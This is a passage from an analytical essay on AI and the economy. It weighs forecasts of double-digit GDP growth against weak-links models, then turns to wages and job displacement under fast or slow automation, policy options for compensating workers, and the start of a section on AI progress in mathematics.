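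Amodei expects healthier populations to ease the strain on pensions and public health care. The Korea Times' *From AI boom to economic bust* (2026) warns of more strain, because treatments for diabetes and similar diseases may extend lives well before anyone can treat dementia. Someone who works from 25 to 65 and dies at 85 has two working years for each year of retirement. If she lives to 95 and still retires at 65, she has only one and a third. To keep the old ratio, she would have to work until nearly 72, which she can do only if the new medicines also keep her healthy.

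## The forecast of double-digit economic growth

Software and medicine are each a modest part of the economy. Forecasts for the whole economy usually refer to gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces in a year. American income per person has grown by about 2 per cent a year, after inflation, for 150 years. Several people in the AI industry expect growth to pass 10 per cent soon.

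In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), the economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas collect some of these predictions. Dario Amodei says AI could push growth to 10 to 15 per cent a year. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that the decade ahead could bring growth of 30 per cent a year or more. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advised people to expect "economic doublings" in the 2030s. Moll and Imas take him to mean growth of 100 per cent a year. This may be unfair, since two doublings in a decade would need only about 15 per cent a year.

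Their own baseline is growth of 4 to 5 per cent a year for the next 10 to 15 years, though they stress that the uncertainty is enormous and don't call it a forecast. They suggest first asking how much richer the country will be in 15 years, then working out the growth rate.

| Growth per year | Size of the economy after 15 years | After 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.3 times | 1.8 times |
| 4.7% | 2 times | 4 times |
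| 10% | 4.2 times | 17 times |
| 16.6% | 10 times | 100 times |
| 30% | 51 times | about 2,600 times |

Growth of 16.6 per cent a year would make Americans ten times as rich by 2041, and anyone who finds that hard to believe should also doubt the growth rate. The table also shows that Moll and Imas's baseline is bold. At 4.7 per cent a year, the economy would double as quickly as world output ever has. Growth is unlikely to reach that rate immediately, and if it stayed at 2 per cent for the first five years, it would have to average 6 per cent over the next ten for the economy to double in the same time.

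Researchers usually reserve "explosive growth" for growth of 30 per cent a year. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* quotes the historian Ian Morris, who thinks even a century of growth at 3.5 per cent a year would require profound changes, because the world doesn't have the resources to make thirty times as much of what it makes now. At 30 per cent a year, the economy would grow thirtyfold in 13 years.

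### Jack Clark's $44 trillion

On 17 October 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the annual meetings of the IMF and the World Bank that American GDP, now about $30 trillion, could reach $44 trillion by 2030. Financial Express' *$44 trillion US economy by 2030?* quotes his condition, "if AI models diffuse into the economy in the coming year", and reports that he knew the number sounded far-fetched.

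Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, the web page that presents the underlying model, gives the figure at 2025 prices, so the growth is real. If the figure included inflation, the claim could be much less impressive, because ordinary growth with 2.5 per cent annual inflation would take a $30 trillion economy to almost $36 trillion in four years without AI. Not all of the real growth comes from AI, since the economy in the model still reaches about $33.5 trillion without it. AI adds roughly $11 trillion.

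*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), the technical paper behind Clark's number, describes three scenarios and attaches no probability to any of them. His number comes from the most extreme one. International Business Times' *Anthropic Co-Founder Claims AI Could Add Trillions To U.S. GDP* (2026) was therefore wrong to report that the model "predicts" these gains.

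The model treats the economy as a collection of tasks. Its users choose how many tasks AI could help with by the start of 2030, how much of that work people give to AI, and how much more productive AI makes the work.

| At the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks within AI's reach | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all human work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
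| Productivity gain on that work | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Share of income going to owners of capital (40% today) | 40.6% | 43.9% | 54.8% |

In the extreme scenario, GDP grows by 40 per cent between mid-2026 and the start of 2030, or about 10 per cent a year on average. The substantial scenario ends up slightly above Moll and Imas's baseline and close to what the public expects. Anthropic surveyed 10,980 American adults about AI's future abilities and use, and the median growth rate implied by their answers was 5.3 per cent.

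Even at the growth rate the extreme scenario reaches in 2030, American output would take four and a half years to double, slightly longer than the four years in Christiano's test.

Much of the growth comes from building more machines and data centres. In the extreme scenario, AI raises the efficiency of the economy by 13.4 per cent, and the stock of capital ends up 56 per cent larger than it would have been without AI. The gain in GDP was 32 per cent, but it fell to 21 per cent when Korinek and colleagues made capital harder to expand and rose to 43 per cent when they let firms obtain as much capital as they wanted at the usual cost.

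The model leaves out robots and some ways AI could speed up research, both of which would raise growth. It also leaves out financial crises, shortfalls in demand and catastrophes, which would lower it. Anthropic reports that some of the economists who reviewed a draft thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment, while others thought the modest scenario understated what the data already show.

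Charles Jones, who co-wrote the paper, also helped develop the best-known sceptical model of AI and growth. The two models use much the same theory, and their results differ so much mainly because of different assumptions about how quickly AI takes over tasks.

### Weak links

In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) model an economy in which producing anything takes many tasks, and a surplus of one doesn't make up for a shortage of another. The tasks in shortest supply are the weak links. The space shuttle Challenger similarly depended on its weakest part. It broke apart in 1986 because rubber seals called O-rings had become brittle in the cold, and it would have been lost even if the rest of the shuttle had been perfect.

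The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one task can stand in for another. Suppose AI multiplies productivity by g in tasks that account for a share s of costs, and the elasticity is σ. If people and machines stay at the tasks they already do, output is multiplied by

[(1 − s) + s × g^((σ − 1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ − 1)).

At an elasticity of 0.5, the formula simplifies to 1/(1 − s + s/g). If AI makes tasks worth 30 per cent of costs ten times as productive, output rises to 1/(0.7 + 0.03), or 1.37 times its old level. Infinite productivity in those tasks would remove only the 0.03, so output cannot exceed 1/0.7, or 1.43 times its old level. At an elasticity of exactly 1, the formula becomes g^s, and the same tenfold improvement doubles output.

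| Elasticity | Tasks 10 times as productive | 100 times | Without limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | output × 1.09 | × 1.09 | × 1.09 |
| 0.5 | × 1.37 | × 1.42 | × 1.43 |
| 0.9 | × 1.88 | × 3.2 | × 25 |
| 1 | × 2.0 | × 4.0 | no ceiling |

At an elasticity of 0.5, nearly all the benefit comes from the first tenfold improvement, and the next one adds about 4 per cent. At 0.9 there is still a ceiling, but it is so high that it would hardly matter for decades. The argument therefore depends on the elasticity, which economists don't know well. Korinek and colleagues use 0.5 but note that estimates range from below 1 to above 1.

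Jones uses the same reasoning in a journal article summarised in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026). Software makes up about 2 per cent of the American economy. If it became free and unlimited, the country would be about 2 per cent richer, assuming an elasticity of 0.5. In another illustration, AI replaces all cognitive labour, which he counts as half of all inputs, and GDP rises by only 19 per cent. That figure matches the formula with an elasticity of 0.2, whereas output could double with an elasticity of 0.5.

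Jones also points out that a desktop computer has roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, yet growth stayed near 2 per cent. This is good evidence that an enormous improvement in one input can have a small effect on total output. It is weaker evidence about the effect of a technology that could take over the other inputs too.

Jones and Tonetti simulated two futures. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, growth reaches only 2.5 per cent by 2075. If AI automates the whole economy as quickly as the computer industry has automated, growth explodes and incomes become infinite around 2060, which in practice means the model stops applying. The explosion happens only after machines take over the last tasks people do.

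These numbers are uncertain. Jones and Tonetti call their paper preliminary, and they identified which tasks firms had automated in the past by asking ChatGPT, a step they call "heroic". Estimates quoted from the paper and from their talks also differ widely. In March, *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) cited a projection that output would be 4 per cent higher by 2040. In July, *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) reported that growth in Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario reaches 13 per cent by 2040. Growth could therefore reach double digits within 15 years despite weak links, if automation is fast enough.

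### The same ceiling at three speeds

A ceiling limits how much richer AI can make a country, but not how quickly the country gets there. The next table spreads the 43 per cent maximum gain over different periods. The last column adds the 2 per cent growth that would have happened anyway.

| Time taken to reach the ceiling | Growth from AI | Total growth |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | about 20% a year | about 22% |
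| 10 years | 3.6% | 5.7% |
| 30 years | 1.2% | 3.2% |

With this ceiling on the gain from AI, total growth exceeds 10 per cent if the whole gain arrives in less than about five years, and falls back to 2 per cent afterwards. An optimist who predicts 20 per cent growth and a sceptic who predicts 3 per cent could therefore fully agree about what AI will eventually do.

The economy is the same size after thirty years on all three paths, but the country that reaches the ceiling in two years gets roughly twice as much extra output over the thirty years as the country that takes all thirty. A sudden take-off would thus bring a large economic benefit as well as more disruption. Michigan Public's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact* (2026) observes that faster growth could also bring in much more tax revenue to support workers who lose out. A government would need to have the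 taxes and the support in place within two years, which is very little time to design them.

The ceiling may also depend on how fast automation happens. The 43 per cent figure assumes that people and machines stay at their old tasks. If those no longer needed for the automated tasks can move to the weak links, the tenfold improvement raises output by 58 per cent and the ceiling rises to 104 per cent. Such moves take years, so an economy that automates 30 per cent of its work in two years would at first gain close to the lower figure, then grow further as people retrained. If the same automation took thirty years, most people could move as the tasks changed.

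### Moll and Imas's five assumptions

Moll and Imas agree with the optimists about more than their title suggests. They think an explosion in AI capabilities is already under way, and they accept that nothing in standard growth theory rules out an explosion in output. They argue that double-digit growth requires five things to be true at once:

1. AI automates work quickly and throughout the economy.
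2. People continue to spend heavily on whatever AI automates.
3. Somebody buys the additional output, and firms invest in producing it.
4. AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy a lot of economic value.
5. AI automates research, so that technology improves explosively.

The condition of fast automation everywhere is hard to meet, because AI has so far spread unevenly. Programmers have adopted it quickly, but a hospital or a building firm has to change far more than its software. Moll and Imas suspect that people in the AI industry extrapolate from their own surroundings, where work has changed very quickly. They also mention motivated reasoning and the appeal of elegant mathematics. These biases would explain an error by the optimists, but they aren't evidence of one.

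The spending point is another form of the weak-links argument. AI's contribution to growth depends on the share of spending that goes to what it makes, and that share falls as the price falls. With an elasticity of 0.5 and workers free to move, tasks that start at 30 per cent of spending drop to 12 per cent after a tenfold improvement and 4 per cent after a hundredfold improvement. Further improvements then apply to a much smaller part of the economy. Moll and Imas expect spending to shift towards messy jobs that are hard to automate, scarce physical inputs, and services that people want from other people.

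In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Imas discusses the fear that an automated economy would decline for lack of demand, because people who lost their wages could no longer buy its products. The owners of the machines would receive the income instead, and they could spend or invest it. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, total labour income is almost the same as it would be without AI, so nearly all the additional GDP goes to owners of capital. Growth then depends on whether those owners want to build more, and they may not if they doubt that anyone will buy the output.

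Cyberattacks belong in this list because, in the weak-links model, the same structure that limits the benefits of AI also makes its failures expensive. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) warns in its abstract that damage to a single link can be very costly. For example, if a task such as processing payments accounts for 5 per cent of costs and the elasticity is 0.5, making it ten times as productive raises output by about 5 per cent. An attack that cuts the task to a tenth of its normal level lowers output by 31 per cent until somebody repairs it.

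The assumption about research is that AI can make technology improve faster. Research as a whole may not speed up as much as its theoretical parts, partly because new medicines need slow trials.

It would be hard for all five assumptions to hold for a decade. But Moll and Imas go too far when they say that any double-digit growth requires all five. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, growth reaches 15.4 per cent even though faster research contributes almost nothing by 2030. Rapid automation of office work and heavy investment are enough. Without robots, growth this fast would probably be brief, since AI can take over cognitive work only once. Moll and Imas's objections are therefore much stronger against 15 years of such growth than against two or three.

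They have also bet that American GDP per person will grow by less than 15 per cent in every year through 2033. The bet tests the wilder forecasts better than it tests their own, because they would win it even if growth ran at 12 per cent throughout and their article turned out to be badly wrong.

### The case for explosive growth

Economies normally can't grow very fast just by building machines, because each machine needs people to work with it. If a country doubles its capital but keeps the same workers, output rises by only about a third. Jones and Tonetti credit several economists, including Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek, with highlighting what could happen if AI automated both production and research. If machines could do every job, including physical work done by robots, they would supply labor as well as capital. Doubling their number would then double output, including the output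 of new machines.

Growth would then equal the share of output that the economy invests, divided by the capital needed to produce a dollar of output a year, minus the rate at which capital wears out. Korinek and colleagues assume that each dollar of yearly output requires $3.50 of capital and that 5 per cent of capital wears out each year. If the economy invests a quarter of its output, growth would be 0.25/3.5 − 0.05, or about 2 per cent a year.

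Replacing all workers with machines would not by itself cause explosive growth if the machines were as expensive as today's capital. But if AI and robots cut the capital needed for each dollar of annual output from $3.50 to $1, growth would rise to 20 per cent a year. If their owners also invested half the output, it would be 45 per cent. Growth would depend mainly on how long it takes a collection of robots, mines, factories and power stations to produce a copy of itself. Land and minerals could still limit growth, though perhaps only after the economy had grown many times over.

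Human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the total cognitive labour of AI systems is growing more than 500 times as fast as that of humans. This makes little difference while the AI total is small, but once it rivals the human total, overall research effort should start growing far faster. They expect a century of technological progress in less than a decade, and probably a rapid expansion of industry as well. If that progress raised output as much as a century of 2 per cent growth does, the economy would grow about sevenfold in ten years, or 22 per cent a year.

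Korinek and colleagues model research very differently. They assume that the share of GDP a country spends on research follows a fixed path, that new ideas get harder to find, and that physical tasks slow researchers down. Even in their extreme scenario, the stock of ideas is only 0.6 per cent higher by 2030 than it would be without AI. They leave out some of the feedback between research and automation, and say their estimate is probably a lower bound. More than one of their reviewers thought it was too low.

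Each side mainly objects to what the other assumes about AI's abilities. Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040, on the view that automation will come sooner than Jones is willing to imagine. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues observe in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) that AI researchers tend to assume AI will match humans across almost all intellectual work, while most economists don't. They add that the low estimates consider only models such as GPT-4. The sceptics reply that even with a brilliant AI, some essential task would still depend on people or scarce materials, and that this task would limit growth.

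AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* illustrates the resulting gap. The economist Daron Acemoglu projects that AI will raise American productivity by a total of 0.71 per cent over ten years, while Korinek's scenarios reach growth of 18 per cent in a single year. These figures don't contradict each other, because Acemoglu is estimating the effect of a limited technology and Korinek is exploring what follows if AI can do far more.

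Historical evidence supports both sides. Growth stayed near 2 per cent through electrification, the car and the computer. But in Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, a debate on the subject, the researcher Tamay Besiroglu cites the faster growth that came with the Industrial Revolution and probably with farming. He also notes that poor countries catching up with rich ones have often grown by more than 10 per cent a year, which shows that people can build factories and cities at that speed. However, those countries were mostly copying existing technology and moving workers out of farming, and a rich country can do neither on the same scale.

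The optimists have the better argument about what would happen if machines could do everything. Moll and Imas hardly dispute it, and they make no claim about the economy of 2080 or 2100. They argue that the remaining tasks will take longer than 10 or 15 years to automate. They are therefore predicting a gradual take-off, which could still end in explosive growth.

### Adoption and productivity so far

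Anton Korinek told Michigan Public, "If the AI can do amazing things but nobody uses it ..." In late 2025, 18 per cent of American firms used AI, according to Census Bureau surveys cited by Korinek and colleagues. The firms that used AI employed 32 per cent of workers, because large firms were more likely to use it.

These figures overstate how widely AI is used, because a firm counts as a user even if it uses AI for only a few tasks. Korinek and colleagues estimate that in mid-2026 AI could usefully help with 14 per cent of tasks, and that people used it for about a tenth of that work. AI was therefore involved in about 1.4 per cent of all human work in the economy.

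This would explain why AI has had so little visible effect on national productivity. In the model, the gain in productivity is roughly the share of work done with AI, times the gain on that work, times labour's 60 per cent share of income. For mid-2026 this gives a total gain of 0.25 to 0.4 per cent, about as much as American productivity normally gains in three to five months. This figure is calculated rather than measured, and national statistics can't reliably detect an effect that small. The lack of a visible boom is therefore weak evidence against the optimists, though the gains that individual programmers report are equally weak evidence for a boom across the economy.

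Growth in actual use will be more informative. The share of work done with AI has to double about every 28 months from its mid-2026 level to reach the modest scenario by the start of 2030, about every 13 months to reach the substantial one, and every nine or ten months to reach the extreme one. Korinek and colleagues find that almost all the difference in GDP between the scenarios appears after 2027. If their extreme scenario is right, the government and everyone else will have perhaps two years between the first clear sign in the growth figures and an economy a third larger than it would have been.

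## Wages and jobs on a slow path and a fast one

Wages don't necessarily rise when a country gets richer. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, nearly all the gain goes to the owners of capital. A gradual take-off might be better for workers, but only if the pace affects the level wages eventually reach as well as the disruption along the way. Economists reach different conclusions in their models, mainly because they disagree about whether machines will leave any essential work for people to do.

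### Automation against investment

Automation pushes wages in two directions. It makes whatever machines produce plentiful, which raises the value of work only people can do. It also crowds more people into that work, which lowers their pay. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models which effect is stronger on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can perform every task people can.

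One economic model divides all work into small tasks and ranks them by how much computing a machine needs to do each one. Machines or people can do the tasks below a threshold that rises over time, and only people can do the tasks above it. As in Jones and Tonetti's model, the scarcest tasks limit output. While the tasks that only people can do are the scarce ones, people earn more than machines do. Eventually so few of these tasks remain that some people have to compete with machines, and everyone's wage drops to what a machine earns.

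Suppose there is one unit of labour and K units of capital, the share of all tasks that machines can do is a, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5. Output is then 1/(a²/K + (1 − a)²), and the wage is output squared times (1 − a)², until it reaches its floor of 1. In the table, K is 10.

| Tasks machines can do | Output | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 100% |
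| 50% | 3.6 | 3.3 | 91% |
| 70% | 7.2 | 4.7 | 65% |
| 80% | 9.6 | 3.7 | 38% |
| 90% | 11.0 | 1.2 | 11% |
| All | 11.0 | 1 | 9% |

When 70 per cent of tasks are automated, labour's share of income is close to its share today. As automation rises from 70 to 90 per cent of tasks, output grows by half and the wage falls by three-quarters, even though people are still indispensable for the remaining tenth.

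The table holds capital fixed, but automation also makes investment more profitable, and extra machines make the remaining human work scarcer again. If automation jumps from 70 to 80 per cent overnight, the wage falls by 21 per cent. If the same change happens slowly enough for capital to double, the wage rises by 66 per cent. Capital growing at 7 per cent a year would take about ten years to double.

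### What a slower pace changes

Korinek and Suh simulate four futures. In the first, machines take over 1 per cent of the remaining human tasks each year, so automation is never complete, and wages and output both grow by about 2 per cent a year. Two others reach full automation, one after 20 years and the other after 5. In the 20-year case, wages rise slightly and then collapse before machines can do everything. In the 5-year case, they collapse after about three years. With their starting values, the wage ends up at about 36 per cent of its initial level in both cases, though workers on the slower path have more good years first.

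In the fourth future, a burst of automation is followed by a long tail of tasks that are hard to automate. Wages collapse, but start growing again around the ninth year, when investment catches up. A worker who was 55 when the burst began might never benefit from that growth.

If some tasks always stay out of reach, speed can change the long-run outcome too. The formulas and starting values in the paper imply the following:

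| Remaining human tasks automated each year | Long-run wage growth per year |
|---|---|
| 1% | 2% |
| 5% | 10% |
| 9% | 18% |
| 15% | 6% |
| More than 18% | None, after a collapse |

The model's growth rates are implausibly high because it assumes very productive capital, but the pattern is still informative. Faster automation helps workers until investment can no longer keep up, and then hurts them, so the slowest path is not the best one for wages.

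A government could also slow automation down. Korinek and Suh calculate that in the 20-year case, a government that cared only about wages would leave automation alone until about year 14 and hold it back from then on. Wages would keep growing instead of collapsing. The country would lose little output at first, but eventually it would give up almost all of what it could have produced. Everyone would have far more if automation continued unrestricted and workers actually received a share of the proceeds.

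Two extensions of the model have opposite effects on wages. If production also needs something in fixed supply, such as land or minerals, wages eventually fall even when automation is slow. If AI speeds up research, better technology can raise wages again after a collapse.

The basic model leaves out much of what makes job loss painful. In the model, workers move between tasks instantly and nobody is unemployed. A single household does all the work and owns all the capital, so it gets richer while its wages collapse. Most real families live on their pay and own little besides their home.

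### A wage set by computing costs

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, assumes that AGI arrives and computing power then grows without limit. He distinguishes bottleneck work, such as producing energy, which must increase for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, such as hospitality or crafts, which can stay fixed. In his model, machines eventually do all kinds of bottleneck work, sometimes alongside people, while people may keep some supplementary work to themselves.

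The long-run wage depends on how much computing power it takes to replace a person. Suppose replacing an hour of an accountant's work takes computing power that could otherwise produce $40 worth of goods. Employers will pay her up to $40 an hour, because she frees that computing power for other uses, but above that they would use the machine. Work that stays entirely human pays less than the cost of automating it, since otherwise firms would automate it.

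Wages therefore stop rising while the economy keeps growing. If all human work is equivalent to 10 units of computing and machines supply another 10, workers receive half of all income. When machines supply 990 units, workers receive 1 per cent, although their pay buys as much as before.

Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10^16 and 10^18 operations a second, and that all the world's computers together perform about 10^21. Eight billion brains would therefore have between 80,000 and 8 million times the computers' capacity. If computing power doubled every year, the computers would take roughly 16 to 23 years to match the brains, and labour's share would fall to a half only then. These estimates are crude, and a machine may need far less computing than a brain to do the same job. But they suggest that labour's share could take decades to disappear even if somebody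 invented AGI tomorrow.

Restrepo also proves that workers as a group would earn at least as much as they did before AGI, because otherwise some of them could set up a zone without it and carry on as before. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) object in *Discussion*, a reply to his paper, that he compares AGI with an economy that has no automation, whereas today's is already partly automated. Korinek and Suh's model supports the objection. In the first table, the wage under full automation equals the wage with no automation, but it is less than a quarter of the peak in between.

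*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) disputes the premise that machines can do everything at a finite cost. If machines can never do one essential kind of physical work, and that work always earns, say, 20 per cent of income, workers keep that share and their pay grows with the economy. The result assumes an elasticity of substitution of exactly 1 between physical and cognitive work, and it shows how much wages depend on whether at least one essential kind of work still needs people.

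In Restrepo's model, the final wage is the same however the economy gets there, but the transition can be smooth or abrupt. If computing power is scarce, firms automate each task only when they can spare the computing, so wages change continuously and workers move to other tasks gradually. If computing power is plentiful and automation depends on better algorithms, firms adopt each breakthrough at once. Employment in the affected task drops overnight, while people whose work can't yet be automated may get a large temporary pay rise. Cheaper AI could therefore make the transition rougher by removing the shortage that would have spread it out.

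Thompson and colleagues expect some tasks to be automated only when more computing power is available, and others only when algorithms improve. They also point out that feasible automation is often too expensive to be worthwhile. They cite a computer vision study estimating that employing people would remain cost-effective for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year.

### If 30 per cent of jobs vanish

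Neither model includes people between jobs, so a simpler calculation is useful. Suppose AI eliminates 30 per cent of today's jobs. That is 1.5 per cent of them a year over 20 years, or 15 per cent a year over 2 years.

Around four million Americans turn 65 each year, about 2.5 per cent of the number employed, but most of them work in jobs that are not disappearing. If the threatened jobs have a proportionate share of older workers, retirements from them equal about 0.75 per cent of the total workforce each year, enough to absorb half of a 1.5 per cent annual loss.

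| | Over 20 years | Over 2 years |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs lost each year | 1.5% | 15% |
| Retirements from those jobs each year | about 0.75% | about 0.75% |
| Share of losses that retirement covers | about half | about a twentieth |

Ordinary turnover is much larger. In the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' survey of employers, a little over 3 per cent of workers left or lost their jobs each month in 2025, or around 40 per cent over the year. Layoffs alone came to about 13 per cent for the year. The slow path would add about a tenth to normal layoffs even if nobody retired, and the fast one would roughly double them.

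These comparisons understate how hard the fast path would be to manage. In ordinary turnover, most people who leave a job are replaced, but the jobs eliminated on the fast path would not reopen. The fast path would eliminate five times as many jobs as American employers cut in the recession that began in late 2007. They cut about 6 per cent of jobs, and employment took more than four years after its low point to recover.

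If no new work appeared, every 100 workers would be left with 70 jobs on either path. Replacing the lost jobs on the slow path would take new jobs equal to 1.5 per cent of the total each year, which an economy has a reasonable chance of creating. American employment grew by between 1 and 2 per cent a year for most of the 2010s. Nothing in peacetime suggests that it could grow by 15 per cent a year for two years, as the fast path would require, with most of the new workers needing different skills.

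Speed also affects who loses out. On the slow path, an employer can shrink by not replacing people who leave, which protects its existing staff but shuts out newcomers. On the fast path, it has to dismiss staff of every age.

### Young workers since ChatGPT

American data already show something like the slow pattern. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used records on 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month from the payroll company ADP. They followed the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and sorted occupations into five groups by how exposed their tasks are to language models.

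After ChatGPT came out in November 2022, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10 per cent in the other three. For every 100 young workers they started with, the exposed occupations ended up with 89, but would have had 110 if they had grown as fast as the others. Nearly half of this 19 per cent gap comes from growth in the other occupations. The gap was 15 per cent in July 2025.

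Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Across all ages, employment in the most exposed group grew by about 4 per cent, compared with 6 per cent for the whole sample. Firms mainly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing many more, and the effect has been larger on the number of jobs than on base pay. The losses are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, while employment is flat or rising where they use it mainly to help with their own work.

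Remote work, rather than AI, could explain the gap. Many jobs that AI can do can also be done from home, and firms may avoid hiring beginners whom nobody can train in person. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that the gap persists when they control for remote work, leave out technology firms, or account for higher interest rates. They add that remote work wouldn't obviously explain why the losses are greatest where AI replaces tasks.

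Education is harder to dismiss as an explanation for the employment gap among young workers, because the gap shrinks when the researchers control for the level of education in each occupation. This could mean either that something other than AI has hurt graduates or that AI affects them most. Some of the divergence also began before ChatGPT, and the gap is larger in the ADP sample than in national surveys. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, the researchers' summary of the new results, says they cannot yet tell definitively whether AI is the cause.

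Other research is mixed. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, reports that other studies have found similar declines in the hiring of young workers exposed to AI in America and Britain, beginning in 2022. ChatGPT came out in the last weeks of that year, so it can't explain any decline that started earlier. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026) cites a study by Humlum and Vestergaard that found small effects on earnings and hours despite rapid adoption of chatbots.

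Hiring can slow without causing a spike in graduate unemployment. Someone who can't find work as a programmer may take a worse job or stay at university, and official statistics count neither as unemployment. A stable unemployment rate is therefore good evidence against mass displacement but weak evidence that young people's careers are unharmed.

### Whether society could afford to compensate workers

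Altman expects rapid growth to allow new policies, and the best-known candidate is a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. Paying $1,000 a month to each of roughly 270 million American adults would cost about $3.2 trillion a year, or nearly 11 per cent of GDP. If the economy doubled, the same payment would cost about 5 per cent. Doubling takes 35 years at 2 per cent growth but only a little over seven at 10 per cent.

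But $1,000 a month would not replace most people's wages. A stricter test is whether the owners of capital could afford to keep workers as well off as they are now. In the next table, the economy starts at 100, with 60 going to workers.

| Size of the economy | Labour share | Workers earn | Transfer needed | Share of capital income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 40% | 44 | 16 | 24% |
| 200 | 20% | 40 | 20 | 13% |
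| 1,000 | 1% | 10 | 50 | 5% |

Compensating workers is hardest to afford when AI is just good enough to replace many of them but does not make the economy much richer. In the bottom row, people have almost no role in the economy, yet a small tax on capital would protect their incomes. So if AI is as productive as Altman expects, he is right that compensation is affordable.

If income moves from wages to profits, governments will have to tax different things to raise the same revenue. Payroll taxes, which fall only on earnings, provide about a third of American federal revenue, while corporate income tax provides around a tenth. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, study how federal debt would respond to several combinations of faster productivity growth, job displacement and a higher capital share of income.

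### Whether workers could insist on it

In April 2026 OpenAI published a 13-page paper, "Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age". According to QOSHE's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (2026), a repost of a Fortune article, the company wanted to rethink everything from the tax system to the length of the working day, and Altman compared the task to the New Deal. This partly answered Yglesias, who had wanted Altman to name his policies. Critics called the ideas a cover for "regulatory nihilism". Their suspicion is understandable, since proposing a new tax system costs a company nothing until a legislature adopts it, but it doesn't show that the proposals are bad.

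Kaushik Basu, a former chief economist of the World Bank, accepts in The Manila Times (2026) that people may need a basic income but doubts that it would be enough. He fears that if a few billionaires control AGI, they could gain power over everyone else and end democracy, and that even today's millionaires could end up in the underclass. He proposes a "universal basic share", which would limit how much of the world's wealth any person or small group can hold.

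Basu's proposed limit on wealth addresses the right problem, because a basic income that depends on the goodwill of the powerful is insecure. But governments would have to be strong enough to enforce the limit against the richest people, and they would have to act together, since wealth can move abroad. The limit would therefore be much easier to introduce before wealth became concentrated. Restrepo suggests treating computing power as a public resource and sharing the returns, which would also be easier to arrange early.

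Workers can demand any of this partly because they are needed. Restrepo writes that if half of all people stopped working today, the economy would collapse, whereas in an AGI world they "would not be missed". A strike would then threaten nobody, and although people could still vote, Thompson and colleagues worry that wealth could give AI's owners overwhelming political power.

As AI advances, compensating workers becomes more affordable, but workers become less able to insist on it. The period when the economy is already much richer but still depends on human labor could last many years on a gradual path, and perhaps only a few months on a sudden one. That longer period is a stronger reason to prefer a gradual take-off than the smoother job market, though it helps only if workers use the time to secure compensation.

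### Displacement without a crisis

Governments may not use the extra time that a slow path gives them. A sudden collapse in employment would be impossible to ignore, whereas a slow decline might never force anyone to act. In March and April 2020, America lost about 22 million jobs to the pandemic, and Congress passed a relief package of about $2 trillion within weeks. Between 2000 and 2010, American manufacturers cut nearly six million jobs, a third of the total, and Congress did nothing on that scale for the workers who lost them. The gap for young workers since 2022 is even easier to overlook, because news reports of layoffs don't include people who were never hired.

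The pandemic payments are a poor model for dealing with permanent job losses. Congress designed them to support people until their jobs came back, and the extra federal unemployment benefits ended in September 2021. After a sudden take-off, the jobs would not come back, and the government would have to negotiate a lasting settlement with companies that no longer needed the workers. A slow path would at least give the government time to try a policy and replace it if it failed.

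Manufacturing is still an uncomfortable precedent, because its workers got little help even though they had ten years, a vote and an economy that needed them. Some economists are trying to prompt a response before a crisis. In July 2026, sixteen Nobel laureates joined a call to prepare for AI's economic effects, titled "We Must Act Now", according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab. One early step would be a law that automatically raises payments whenever labour's share of income falls below a set level. It would cost little if the sceptics are right about AI, and the payments would not depend on workers still having the power to demand them later.

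## Mathematics, 2023 to 2026

Another advantage of a law that raises payments automatically is that nobody has to recognise a take-off in time. This may be difficult, because steady progress and an explosion can look alike to people living through them. Mathematics is a good field for examining this problem because AI has improved very quickly there and most results can be dated and checked.

### The record

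OpenAI's GPT-3 got about a quarter of four-digit additions right in 2020, and language models still made mistakes on such sums in 2023. In July 2025, when Epoch AI launched Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of 50 research-level problems, the best model solved about 5 per cent. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 per cent, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, and Epoch had declared the tier saturated, meaning its problems were too easy to reveal differences between the best models.

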